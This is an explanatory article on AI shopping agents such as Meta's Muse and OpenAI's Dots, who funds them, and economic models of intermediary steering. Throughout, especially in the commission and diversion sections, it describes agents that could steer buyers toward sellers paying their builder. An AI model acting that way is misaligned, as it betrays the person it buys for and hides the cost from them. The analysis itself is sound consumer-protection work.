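# AI agents that buy on people's behalf: who builds them and whose interests they serve

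## Who builds the agents that shop for people, and who pays for them?

An AI shopping agent is a program, built on a large language model, that searches for goods and services on a person's behalf and compares them. Comparison websites have done the searching for decades, but many agents can also buy, by opening a web browser, filling in a shop's order form and submitting a payment. They reached a mass public in the autumn of 2026, when Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released an agent named Muse on September 8, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched its own agents, Dots, three weeks later. Shops and service firms also run agents, which answer customers and try to sell to them. Most companies that build agents for buyers also take money from sellers, or plan to, through advertising, fees on sales or a shop of their own.

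### One purchase, from request to payment

Suppose a ChatGPT subscriber in the United States asks a Dot to buy a pair of running shoes for under $100. The subscriber is the principal, the person or firm for whom an agent acts, and the Dot is the buyer's agent. OpenAI is the Dot's builder. Building an agent includes both training the model that interprets the request and offering the finished agent to the public. OpenAI does both for Dots, and it also decides how much computing power a request gets. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that since November 2026 OpenAI has routed Dots' tasks to models that use less computing power than its most expensive one.

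In other cases, one company trains the model and another runs the shopping agent. In 2025, Amazon introduced Buy for Me, an agent that orders goods from other companies' websites, and ran it partly on Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic shaped what the model could do, and Amazon decided where the agent would shop and on what terms.

The Dot searches shops' websites for the shoes, and retailers can help it by uploading product feeds, which are structured lists of their goods. Some shops also have a seller's agent, an AI system that answers questions, bargains or sells for a business. In ChatGPT, the subscriber can open such a shop's profile and ask its agent whether the shoes run narrow. That agent works for the shop, although it is in the same app as the Dot.

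Payment goes through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa and announced in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the steps. The subscriber reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan, which records what the subscriber allowed. The card network issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so that neither the Dot nor the shop sees the real details. The shop keeps control of the price, charges the token, ships the shoes and handles any return.

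The subscriber pays the shop for the shoes and OpenAI for the subscription, and the shop pays the usual card fees. Constantin, citing CNBC, reports that OpenAI takes no share of the sale for now. Such a share would be a commission, which a seller pays to an intermediary when a sale goes through.

Commissions matter because the agent picks the shop. Suppose two shops sell the same shoes on the same delivery terms, one for $90 and the other for $95, and only the more expensive shop pays the agent's builder a commission, of 4%. A loyal agent chooses what is best for the person it acts for, within the task given, whatever the builder would earn from another choice, so it buys the $90 pair. An agent that buys the $95 pair because of the commission is steering, which means moving a buyer toward an option because it pays the intermediary more. The builder gains $3.80 and the buyer loses $5, but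 the buyer may never notice, having asked for shoes under $100 and got them. An agent that pays $95 because it failed to find the cheaper shop has made a mistake but has not been disloyal.

### Commission from sellers: Muse and Instinct

Meta intends to earn from Muse mainly by charging businesses a fee when the agent helps them complete a sale. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors about the fee on October 21, as Osmonbekov reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026). Consumers can use Muse for free, but Meta sells subscriptions for heavier use or more advanced models. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse in its first six weeks, and a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was more than $200.

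Zuckerberg also told investors that he expects Muse to bring in more over time than Meta's apps do now, which is "several hundreds of dollars annually" for each American user, chiefly from advertising. At an illustrative commission of 4%, Meta would earn $8 on a $200 purchase. To earn $300 a year from one person, it would need about $7,500 of that person's annual spending to pass through Muse, or roughly three $200 purchases a month. This suggests that Meta needs either a higher rate or a large part of a household's shopping.

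Meta usually builds a large audience before it looks for revenue. When an analyst asked whether it could do the same with Muse, Zuckerberg said Meta would seek revenue "somewhat sooner on this than our normal playbook". In *Meta's Muse AI*, Sunny K S links this remark to the computing bill and to the amount of shopping already under way. Meta spent almost $35 billion on servers, data centres and other capital goods in the third quarter of 2026 and reported negative free cash flow of $2.1 billion. An agent that works in the background all day costs far more to run than a chatbot that waits for questions. Because most users pay nothing, Meta has to recover that cost from somebody else.

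Muse buys things slightly differently from a Dot. According to *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only* (Rijo, 2026), Muse runs on its own machine in Meta's cloud, with its own browser. A separate program, Sentinel, must approve everything Muse sends to the internet and determines when to ask the person for permission. The payment processor Stripe generates a single-use card number. An inspection of the app's code found three separate checkout paths, one of which sends orders for Shopify merchants over the Universal Commerce Protocol, an open standard that Google launched with Shopify and several retailers in January 2026. Meta says it does not share Muse conversations with its advertising systems, but that promise does not affect the planned fee, which Meta would collect independently of its advertising business.

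The startup Instinct has chosen the same source of income. None of the large platforms owns it, though some accounts have left its ownership unclear. Its founder, Noah Shinn, runs it, and its investors include the venture capital firms Sequoia and Benchmark and the investment company Coatue. In September 2026 it raised $1 billion at a valuation of $10 billion, as Dotson reported in *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation* (2026); a month earlier investors had valued it at $2.5 billion. Instinct has no app. Each agent has a phone number, an email address and a computer in the cloud, and people text it, call it or forward it their mail. By the end of September, people were buying through Instinct at a rate of more than $1 billion a year, about half of it for travel, even though new users still needed an invitation.

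In an interview published by the Chinese business site Huxiu, *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026), Shinn rejected advertising, arguing that an agent funded by it would manipulate its users. Instinct would instead stay free for consumers and charge businesses a commission, as Apple Pay and American Express do, which Shinn argued keeps the company's interests in line with its users'. The comparison is only partly right, because a card company collects its fee at whichever shop the customer has chosen, whereas an agent often chooses the shop. Whether Shinn is right therefore depends partly on whether every business pays the same rate and whether the agent buys as readily from businesses that pay nothing.

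### Subscriptions and advertising: OpenAI

OpenAI charges the user. Dots at first required ChatGPT's Pro plan, at $100 a month. On December 2, 2026, the company opened them to the Plus plan, at $20, and extended them to Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. The head of ChatGPT's consumer business had called Dots "compute-heavy", and Forlini says OpenAI delayed the wider release until it had models that did the same work more cheaply. A subscription gives the builder a reason to please the user, who can cancel, and it brings in the same amount whichever shop the Dot picks.

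But OpenAI, which makes Dots, also sells advertising to shops. It began placing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. By August 31 they were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which describes advertising as one pillar of the business and as support for the free version of ChatGPT. By October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the company offered ads in 89 countries, according to its announcement *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Since September, companies that advertise through Amazon have also been able to buy space in ChatGPT, according to Hale's *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal* (2026).

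Subscriptions still bring in much more than advertising. ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users at the end of September, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). Even if they paid only $5 a month on average, they would bring in $6 billion a year, six times August's annualized advertising revenue. OpenAI can therefore afford to keep the two apart for now, but it expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, and advertising is growing fast.

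OpenAI says advertisers cannot pay to appear in ChatGPT's answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes two separate systems. One writes the reply. The other turns the conversation into search queries, looks for advertisements that might match, and has a language model nominate candidates. They are separate partly so that a fault in the advertising system cannot delay an answer. The separation also makes it harder for an advertisement to end up in a reply by accident. But OpenAI could still train the model that writes replies with some regard to revenue, and outsiders have only the company's word on whether it does.

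The company has also tried commissions. In September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy from sellers on Etsy, the craft marketplace, without leaving the chat. Merchants paid "a small fee" on each completed purchase. OpenAI's announcement, *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), gave no figure, but Endertech, a web-development firm, put the fee at 4% for Shopify merchants. OpenAI promised in the announcement that the fee would not influence product results and that items with Instant Checkout would get no preference in them. The next sentence said that when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them on factors including availability, price, quality and "whether Instant Checkout is enabled". OpenAI's stated reason was a smoother experience for the user, and buyers do benefit from being able to purchase in two taps. But the merchants with Instant Checkout were also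 the ones that paid the fee, so favoring them for convenience would have produced the same ranking as favoring them for commission.

OpenAI moved away from Instant Checkout within months and introduced a redesigned tool for finding and comparing products by March 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) reports that OpenAI then turned its business tools toward helping people discover companies and products. In November, OpenAI brought buying back with ChatGPT Wallet, this time without a commission. CNBC's report says this is the case "for now," so OpenAI could add one later.

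### Amazon, Google and Perplexity

Unlike Meta and OpenAI, Amazon owns the store. Alexa for Shopping helps people find and buy goods in Amazon's store, where Amazon sells its own stock, collects fees from independent sellers and charges brands for prominent placement. Buy for Me covers goods Amazon does not stock. The shopper stays in Amazon's app while the agent completes the order on another brand's website. With either service, Amazon earns money at several points in the process, and it earns most when the purchase stays in its store.

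Google makes most of its money from advertising, much of it bought by retailers that want to appear when people search for products. In November 2025 it added an agent that tracks an item's price, alerts the shopper when the price falls to a chosen level and, once the shopper confirms, buys the item on the retailer's site with Google Pay. Another Google tool calls local shops to ask about stock and prices. Because Google runs no large general store, it has less reason than Amazon to care which retailer makes the sale, though it does have reason to care which retailers advertise.

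Perplexity, an AI search company, builds the web browser Comet, whose assistant can act on a user's open pages and use the accounts they are logged into. The company entered shopping earlier than most. LaMontagne's *AI Agents Want to Shop for You* reports that in 2024 it announced "Buy with Pro", a feature that worked with PayPal and gave access to more than 5,000 merchants. Perplexity gives the browser away and sells subscriptions for heavier use. It has no shop and no advertising business on the scale of Google's, so it has weaker conflicts of interest but less money to run agents.

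### Agents that work for the seller

Retailers have built agents as well. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) lists Walmart, Disney and Uber among the companies with AI personal shoppers. In an example from LaMontagne, a Walmart agent asked to plan a unicorn-themed birthday party for eight children could draw on the store's party supplies, bakery and toy department at once. This saves the parent time, but the term "personal shopper" can mislead because the agent still acts for Walmart. Nobody would expect it to mention that a rival sells the same balloons for less.

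Businesses that cannot build an agent can pay another company to supply one. Sierra, which Bret Taylor and Clay Bavor founded in 2023, supplies AI agents that handle customer service and sales for other firms. It charges its clients largely by outcome, for example when the agent resolves a complaint, sells an upgrade or persuades a customer not to cancel. An agent may be friendly to customers, but if its supplier is paid when it prevents cancellations, it works for the business.

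In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a similar service inside ChatGPT, called Business Agents, for online shops and service firms in the United States. *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an agent must disclose that it is an AI, keep its prices accurate and avoid pressure tactics. ChatGPT labels the chat and keeps it separate from its own answers. Businesses can also see how often ChatGPT mentions them and how many people click through to their websites. They can pay to have their agents appear as advertisements, though OpenAI says that paying does not change how often ChatGPT recommends them. OpenAI therefore supplies agents to both buyers and sellers, and also sells advertising to the sellers.

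Meta wants consumers' agents and businesses' agents to deal with each other directly. With Shopify, Walmart and other partners, it is developing the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for exchanging information securely between them. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, expects agents eventually to stop navigating websites "like a human", but she conceded that adoption would be uneven because many businesses are wary of giving up their direct relationship with customers. Osmonbekov warns that if people stop browsing shops for themselves, Meta gains influence over which sellers they find.

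### What people can hand over today

People can now delegate most of the work of shopping but not the final decision to pay. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists typical jobs for a Dot: watching an internet bill for an unexpected increase and looking for a better deal, searching several websites for an apartment within a budget, or noticing that a television bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and asking the shop to refund the difference. Muse books travel and fills in forms. Instinct's agents cancel subscriptions, read verification codes from websites and pay with the user's bank card.

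Both OpenAI and Meta require a person to approve each purchase. OpenAI expects people to delegate purchases more fully over time, within limits on spending, categories of goods or periods of time, as Steele reported in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). The payment industry is preparing for that. The Agent Payments Protocol, one of several new standards, uses "mandates", which are digitally signed statements of what the agent may look for, what it may put in the cart and what it may pay. The user can revoke them, and a shop or a bank can verify them.

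Approving each purchase protects people well against buying something they never wanted, but much less against steering, because the approval screen shows the chosen item, its price and the payment card without the alternatives the agent passed over.

Sellers also restrict agents. United Airlines said in November 2026 that it would block agents from booking tickets, the banks JPMorgan and Schwab are blocking agents, and Amazon keeps outside agents from buying on its platform. Other websites block agents unintentionally because their fraud filters wrongly flag automated visitors as fraudulent. An agent can only choose among sellers that allow it, so even one that acts in the buyer's interest may miss the best offer.

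Shopping agents seem to do little real bargaining, in which buyer and seller settle on a price that neither had posted. Meta advertises that Muse can negotiate, for example to sell a car for more or lower a bill. But the figures Zuckerberg gave investors cover set-ups, daily use and the size of purchases, not discounts won. The payment systems work from a posted price. Under ChatGPT Wallet, the business sets the price and the user approves the total. Even the refund on the television involves no haggling, because the Dot applies the shop's published price-match policy. For most purchases in late 2026, an agent helps the buyer by finding the right offer, and that search is also where the buyer could be steered.

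### How far people trust the agents

Consumers express more reluctance in surveys than the sales figures suggest. In a *Vogue Business* survey cited by Sataua, only 31% of respondents were willing to hand their shopping to an AI agent, even one that knew their taste and past purchases. About 24% trusted chatbots' recommendations and summaries, 72% would not share their card details, and more than half had never used AI to shop for fashion or beauty. Many people enjoy choosing clothes, so the same respondents might be more willing to let an agent buy something like printer ink. Visa, which has a commercial interest in AI commerce, found in 2025 that 79% of consumers had concerns about data privacy when using it, and LaMontagne notes that these consumers were already interested in AI commerce.

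People's behaviour partly contradicts the surveys. By late September Muse topped Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*. Ten million set-ups in six weeks is a fast start for any app. But a quarter of that number is only about 2.5 million daily users, in two countries with more than 370 million inhabitants, and early adopters are probably more trusting than the rest of the public. The surveys also focus mainly on privacy, payment details and the quality of recommendations, and offer little evidence of how people would react if they learned that a shop had paid the company behind their agent.

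### Builders, payers and conflicts

LaMontagne, writing for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes the choice consumers face using an analogy from the research paper *The Coasean Singularity?*. A "bowling-shoe" agent belongs to the platform or retailer. Like rented shoes at a bowling alley, it is convenient and suits that one place, and the owner decides how it works. A "bring-your-own" agent belongs to the user, follows the user's preferences and works across different shops. It is harder to set up, some shops may not accept it, and somebody still has to pay for it. Organisations such as Consumer Reports are working on the funding problem.

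Muse, Dots and Instinct fall between these types. They work across shops, like a bring-your-own agent, but a company owns them and decides how they earn money. Bob Hedges, a former chief data officer at Visa, told LaMontagne that such companies have little incentive to explain why an agent recommends a particular product, and warned that advertising income will tempt them to compromise its objectivity. The table shows each builder's incentives to do so, but not whether a given agent acts on them.

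| Agent and builder | Who pays the builder | Resulting conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | Businesses, through a planned fee on completed sales; heavier users, through subscriptions; advertisers, through Meta's other apps | Meta earns when a purchase goes through and nothing when Muse advises against it; businesses that pay the fee are worth more to Meta than those that do not |
| Dots (OpenAI) | Subscribers, from $20 a month; no commission for now | Weak for the purchase itself, but the shops a Dot chooses among may be OpenAI's advertising customers |
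| ChatGPT's free version (OpenAI) | Advertisers, including businesses that sponsor their own agents | The user pays nothing and the seller pays for attention |
| Instinct (independent startup) | Businesses, through a planned commission; users pay nothing | The same as for Muse, without an advertising business |
| Alexa for Shopping and Buy for Me (Amazon) | Shoppers, through Amazon's own sales; independent sellers, through fees; brands, through advertising | Amazon gains most when the purchase stays in its store |
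| Google's shopping agents | Advertisers, many of them retailers | Retailers that advertise are worth more to Google than those that do not |
| Comet (Perplexity) | Subscribers | Weak today; the cost of running agents creates pressure to find other income |
| Retailers' own agents, such as Walmart's | The retailer, out of its sales | The agent works for the seller, and the customer may take it for an adviser |
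| Agents from Sierra | The business that hires the agent, largely by outcome | The agent works for the seller, and its supplier earns more when it makes a sale or averts a cancellation |

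## Why would a buyer's agent favour the seller?

An agent's builder has a reason to steer buyers whenever one purchase earns it more than another. That reason is stronger when the gap between commissions is larger and when the builder has less to lose if a buyer finds out. Economists developed most of this theory while studying doctors, financial advisers, shopping malls and search engines, and much of it applies to AI agents.

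### What steering costs and earns

Suppose a buyer who would pay up to $240 for a coffee machine asks an agent to buy one. Two sellers offer the same machine on the same terms apart from price. Seller A charges $200 and pays the agent's builder a $4 commission. Seller B charges $210 and pays the builder $21.

| | Agent picks A | Agent picks B | Change from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's gain (value minus price) | $40 | $30 | −$10 |
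| Builder's commission | $4 | $21 | +$17 |
| Seller's takings after commission | $196 | $189 | −$7 |

Choosing B costs the buyer $10 and earns the builder $17 more. The other $7 comes from the sellers, because B keeps $7 less than A would have, despite charging a higher price.

A loyal agent picks A. Suppose another builder values each dollar of benefit to the buyer at λ dollars. Picking A is then worth 4 + 40λ to the builder and picking B is worth 21 + 30λ, so it picks A only if 10λ is at least 17, or λ is at least 1.7. Even a builder that cared about its users' money as much as its own (λ = 1) would choose B.

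The buyer cannot solve this by paying the builder for loyalty, since the buyer would offer at most $10 for a choice that costs the builder $17. The problem would go away if Seller A raised its commission to $21, because the builder would then earn the same from either sale and any concern for the buyer would lead it to choose A. But A would keep only $179 from the sale, and would probably raise its price to try to recover some of the difference.

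An agent can come to favour B without anyone at the company that builds it programming that preference. If the company tests two versions of the agent and keeps the one that earns more per user, it will tend to keep the version that buys from B.

### The risk that the buyer finds out

Suppose a steered buyer notices with probability *p* and leaves, which costs the builder *V* in future income. For a builder that cares only about income, steering pays when *pV* is below $17. If *V* is $60, *p* must be below about 0.28. If the builder also values the buyer's money as much as its own, the buyer's $10 loss counts against steering too, and the limit drops to about 0.12.

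The more a builder expects to earn from each user, the more careful it has to be about steering them. With *V* at $300, a cautious figure given what Meta hopes to earn from each American user of Muse, steering would lose money if even one in 17 steered buyers noticed and left.

Few buyers are likely to notice, though, because they see only what the agent chose. Manchon (2026) observes in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* that they also cannot tell whether a seller paid for placement. The buyer of the coffee machine would have to repeat the delegated search to find the $200 offer, and even then could not tell whether the agent had steered them or made an honest mistake.

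Manchon also describes a case in which prices were hard to compare. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative had 437 volunteers use identical shopping lists on the delivery service Instacart. At one Safeway store in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59 or $4.79 depending on the shopper, and each volunteer alone would have seen only one price, which would not have looked unusual.

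Steering is also easier to detect on some purchases than on others. Someone who buys the same printer ink every two months will remember the price, whereas someone who buys travel insurance once a year has little to compare it with. A builder that wanted to steer buyers would therefore do best to steer them only on rare purchases, and by small amounts.

### When commissions distort advice and when they improve it

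*Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2011) models an adviser who knows better than the customer which of two products is suitable. Each firm pays the adviser a commission when its product sells. The adviser also benefits when the customer buys the more suitable product, because an unsuitable sale could lead to fines, lost business or a guilty conscience. Customers know that advisers earn commissions and allow for it, but without advice they would not buy at all.

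If the firms pay commissions *f*₁ and *f*₂, the adviser recommends the first product whenever the probability that it is the better match is at least

½ − (*f*₁ − *f*₂) / 2*w*.

With equal commissions the threshold is 50%, and the customer gets honest advice. If the first firm pays $17 more and *w* is $50, the threshold falls to 33%, so the adviser recommends that firm's product even when the chance that it is the right one is only between 33% and 50%. With the same $17 difference and a *w* of $17 or less, the adviser recommends the first firm's product to everyone.

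The difference between the commissions therefore distorts the advice, whatever their level. Two firms with the same costs have the same incentive to pay the adviser, so their commissions end up equal and the advice stays balanced, even if the adviser cares little about customers. An adviser who cares less does collect more, but the money comes out of the firms' profits. This result depends on an assumption favourable to commissions, which is that firms already charge advised customers everything they are willing to pay, so those customers have nothing left to lose. The buyer of the coffee machine does have something to lose, because that buyer starts with a gain of $40.

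Commissions can even help when one firm has lower production costs than the other. That firm earns more on each sale, so it can pay a higher commission and win the customers whom both products suit about equally well. Supplying those customers then uses fewer resources. But if the adviser cares too little about suitability, the lower-cost firm also wins customers who should have bought the other product. Inderst and Ottaviani count gains to firms and advisers as well as to customers, so an outcome they call efficient may leave the buyer no better off.

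Commissions can also give an adviser a reason to find better matches. In an extension of the model, the adviser can invest in better information. Customers will pay more for a product that a well-informed adviser recommends, and firms competing through hidden commissions pass part of that extra revenue on to the adviser. The builder of an AI agent could have a similar reason to improve the agent's search, particularly if the builder had to repay the commission whenever a buyer returned the goods.

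If all sellers paid the same rate, the builder would keep most of this reward but lose most of its incentive to favour one seller over another. At 4% from both coffee-machine sellers, it would earn $8.00 from A and $8.40 from B. It would pick A as long as it valued a dollar of the buyer's money at at least 4 cents, down from $1.70. If A paid nothing and B paid 4%, as could happen if only some businesses paid the fees planned for Muse and Instinct, that minimum would rise to 84 cents.

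Making commissions public has mixed effects. A firm that raises a hidden commission gains recommendations without cutting its price. When the commission is public, customers trust the recommendation less and will pay less for the product, so all firms pay lower commissions. But disclosure reduces the lower-cost firm's commission most, which can shift sales to the higher-cost firm. Inderst and Ottaviani conclude that disclosure can lower efficiency when advisers care a great deal about whether the product suits the customer, and raise it when they care little. In Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers*, Ottaviani says disclosure is "actually good policy" where a broker's future reputation does not matter. An AI agent whose users rarely detect steering is close to that case.

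### Steering without a commission gap

*Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007) shows why an intermediary might send people to the wrong shop first even when both shops pay it the same commission. Supermarkets do something like this when they put milk and bread at the back, so that customers walk past everything else.

In the model, each buyer would prefer one of two stores but does not know which one. The intermediary knows, and it earns money each time a buyer visits a store. It chooses how accurately to direct buyers. If it sends a buyer to the less suitable store first, the buyer may buy something there and then go on to the better one, so the intermediary earns twice.

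Suppose a visit to the preferred store is worth $10 to the buyer, a visit to the other store is worth $4, and each visit takes $6 worth of time and trouble. With perfect directions, the buyer makes one visit and gains $4. With directions no better than a coin toss, the buyer makes one and a half visits on average and gains $3, so the service is still worth using. A busier buyer, for whom each visit takes $9 worth of time and trouble, gains only $1 from perfect directions and stops using the service if its accuracy falls below 80%. The intermediary weighs extra visits from patient buyers against the loss of busy ones. If most buyers are patient, it can earn more by being inaccurate.

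The result is worse if buyers cannot observe how accurately the intermediary directs them. It could then lower its accuracy without losing any buyers, they would expect it to do so, and its directions would end up no better than chance. Hagiu and Jullien conclude that an intermediary benefits from publicly committing to a standard of accuracy. Their basic model leaves out repeat business, which would give the intermediary another reason to be accurate, but by their argument an honest builder still has a commercial reason to let outsiders check its agent.

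Charging buyers for access weakens the incentive to divert them, because the company loses a fee whenever a buyer leaves, but it does not remove that incentive. *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2013) finds that platforms with access fees have weaker incentives to divert than platforms without them. By this reasoning, OpenAI, which charges for Dots, has less to gain from diverting users than the builder of a free agent. If OpenAI introduced commissions, though, a subscription would not cancel the incentive created by a $17 difference between them.

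Stores gain from the extra visits that diversion brings, and in one version of the model diversion pushes them to lower their prices. The model fits some AI systems better than others. A chatbot that shows several products or suggests accessories can lengthen a shopping trip, much as a supermarket does. An agent that comes back with a single item for approval has fewer opportunities to do this.

An agent may also favour the seller when the company that runs it is selling its own goods. Peitz (2025), in *Inflated Recommendations*, finds that a firm may make the most profit with recommendations that are only partly informative, as long as few enough of its customers are picky about what suits them.

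### How steering raises prices

The two prices in the coffee-machine example were fixed, but sellers that have to pay for recommendations will account for that payment when they set their prices. In *Intermediation and Steering*, Teh and Wright (2022) study sellers that choose both a price and a commission, knowing that the intermediary will consider both.

The intermediary in their model ranks each product by its expected commission, which is the commission multiplied by the chance that the buyer accepts the recommendation. A high price counts against a product only because the buyer might refuse it. Suppose the buyer of the coffee machine has a 95% chance of approving A's offer and a 90% chance of approving B's. The builder expects $3.80 from recommending A and $18.90 from recommending B. B's chance of approval would have to fall below about 18% before the builder preferred A.

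Sellers respond by raising their commissions to win the recommendation, then raising their prices to cover the commissions. If the sellers are alike, they all settle on the same commission and the same price. The intermediary then has no reason to favour any of them, so it recommends the product that suits the buyer best. Anyone checking whether the agent chose the best available offer would find nothing wrong, even though the buyer would be paying more than in a market without steering.

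In this model, prices rise with the number of sellers because more of them are bidding for one recommendation. Normally, more sellers would mean lower prices. With very many sellers, the intermediary's profit approaches that of a monopolist selling the best-matched product. Buyers gain from using such an intermediary only if searching for themselves would be difficult enough.

Publishing the ranking rule would not necessarily help. In the online appendix to their article, Teh and Wright consider an intermediary that openly commits to recommending whichever product pays the highest commission, among those priced at or below a cap. If commissions are tied, it recommends the product that suits the buyer best. Sellers all set their prices at the cap and offer their entire margin as commission. Because the commissions are then equal, the recommendations remain accurate, but buyers pay a monopoly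 price. The intermediary itself needs the cap, because without it sellers would keep raising prices to fund higher commissions until hardly anyone bought.

In Teh and Wright's model, sellers compete mainly through price and commission. Favouritism can have better effects where sellers compete through quality. *A model of biased intermediation* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2019) distinguishes between two kinds of market. Under "congruence", the seller earns more from each customer by offering something customers like better. A free app funded by advertising is a plausible example, since people spend more time in a better app. Under "conflict", the seller earns more from each customer by offering a worse deal, as when a shop raises the price of a coffee machine.

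An intermediary's bias brings the favoured seller more customers in either market. Under congruence, this gives the seller more reason to invest in its product, and buyers can be better off than with neutral advice. Under conflict, the seller can raise its price and keep many of its customers, so buyers lose. An earlier version of the work, de Cornière and Taylor (2017), describes the same effects on investment and price. Shopping agents mostly buy products whose prices sellers can raise, which puts these purchases nearer to conflict.

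### Why competition between agents may not help

A loyal agent may not win users from one that steers, even if they know exactly what each does, because the steering agent's builder can share its commission with them. Suppose the coffee-machine buyer can choose between a loyal agent, which buys from A, and a steering agent, which buys from B. The steering agent's builder can offer $11 cashback out of its $21 commission. The buyer then pays $199, a dollar less than through the loyal agent, so a well-informed buyer would choose the steering agent. Its builder still keeps $10, against the loyal builder's $4.

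An intermediary that rewards buyers at sellers' expense can be a worse bargain for buyers than it looks, because sellers adjust their prices. In *Price Coherence and Excessive Intermediation*, Edelman and Wright (2015) analyse intermediaries that give buyers a benefit, charge sellers for it, and prevent sellers from charging the intermediary's users more. Payment cards and travel booking services often work this way. In a shorter account, *Price Coherence*, they call this an "I-choose-you-pay" situation: the buyer picks the intermediary with the best rewards and ignores its fees, because the seller pays them.

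Suppose a shop needs $10,000 from 100 customers and charges each $100. Buying agents then become available, which charge the shop 4% of each sale they handle and give each buyer convenience worth $3. Since the price is the same with or without an agent, every buyer has a reason to use one. When half of them do, the shop has to charge about $102 to cover the fees, and those who still buy directly pay for a service they don't use. When all of them do, the price reaches $104.17. Each buyer is then $1.17 worse off than before the agents existed, but none would gain by giving up their own agent.

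Prices rose in this example because of how the builders earn their money, even though no agent was disloyal and each may have found its user the best offer on the market. In Edelman and Wright's model, competition between intermediaries makes the problem worse, because they try to attract buyers with bigger benefits and charge sellers more to pay for those benefits. The argument depends on shops charging everyone the same price. If a shop could take 4% off for customers who came without an agent, buyers would see what the agent cost and could decide whether it was worth it.

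Ronayne (2015) reaches a similar result in *Price Comparison Websites*. Comparison sites show shoppers more prices, which pushes prices down, but they also charge firms for sales, which pushes prices up. In Ronayne's model the second effect is larger, so introducing any number of sites raises prices for all consumers, including those who never use one. The effect in real markets may differ, since it depends on how many people would otherwise have searched for themselves and on what the sites' contracts allowed.

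Competition would do more to keep agents loyal to buyers if users could see when they had been steered, if they paid for the agent themselves, and if sellers could offer lower prices elsewhere. When users can't see steering, a builder whose agent is loyal has trouble proving that it deserves more customers.

### What changes when the intermediary is an AI agent

Comparison sites and human brokers exist largely because searching takes a lot of time and effort. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Peyman Shahidi, Ben Manning and colleagues ask what happens when AI agents remove most of that work. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the costs of making transactions shape how firms and markets are organised. LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* summarises the argument. People hire human intermediaries because they cost less than doing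 the work oneself, have expertise or have handled many similar deals. AI agents can offer the same advantages, so the researchers expect them to spread first where brokers already work, such as housing, insurance and recruitment.

Easier search should help buyers. An agent can compare thousands of offers, and people can take on tasks that were never worth the trouble, such as getting several quotes for a small building job. Easier search also weakens one source of an intermediary's power, because in Teh and Wright's model a steering intermediary is useful only to buyers who find it hard to search alone. A loyal agent that made searching easy would leave few such buyers. But if only agents that steer make searching easy, buyers will keep using them. Shahidi and colleagues do not predict whether platforms' own agents or agents that users control will prevail. Shahidi told LaMontagne that both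 outcomes are technically feasible and that the choice lies with regulators and the firms that grant access. Their paper is more a framework for thinking about these markets than a formal model of steering.

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) provides such a model for an agent that never steers. Three products compete: premium, standard and budget, in descending order of quality. A platform hosts two of them and earns a commission only on those two. Without AI, buyers compare only the hosted pair. The platform can offer an AI assistant, which shows each buyer the two best products for them, or an AI agent, which picks the best one and asks for approval. Both use the buyer's actual preferences and ignore the platform's commission.

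The buyers are less consistent. When they compare two products, they give too much weight to price or quality, whichever differs more proportionally. As a result, an assistant can rank everything correctly and still leave some buyers worse off.

In an example that uses invented figures but follows the paper's rules, a premium product is worth $240 to a buyer, a standard one $180 and a budget one $80. When price stands out, the buyer counts only 60% of each product's value.

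| | Price without AI | Price with the assistant | Buyer's true gain with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | $90 | $85 | $155 |
| Standard | Not shown | $45 | $135 |
| Budget | $25 | $20 | $60 |

Without AI, the buyer compares the premium product with the budget one. Premium costs 3.6 times as much but is worth only three times as much, so the buyer focuses on price and counts only 60% of each product's value. Premium still appears to offer the larger gain, $54 against $23, and the buyer chooses it for a true gain of $150. The AI assistant instead shows premium and standard, correctly ranking premium first. The buyer again focuses on price, but now standard appears to offer the larger gain, $63 against $59. The buyer switches to standard and gains $135, $15 less than before, even though premium is still on the list and has become cheaper.

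Guo and colleagues call this an "alignment paradox". When it arises, buyers as a group gain from lower prices and access to a third product, but some individuals lose. An agent that chose for the buyer would avoid the mistake and, at these prices, pick premium for a gain of $155.

Sellers might then change their prices. In the model, buyers' excessive attention to price forces sellers to keep prices low, and an agent that gives quality its full weight reduces that pressure. If the premium seller raised its price to $100, the agent would still be right to choose it, but the buyer would gain only $140, or $10 less than without AI. Whether buyers as a group gain or lose depends on which products the platform hosts and how close in quality the third one is.

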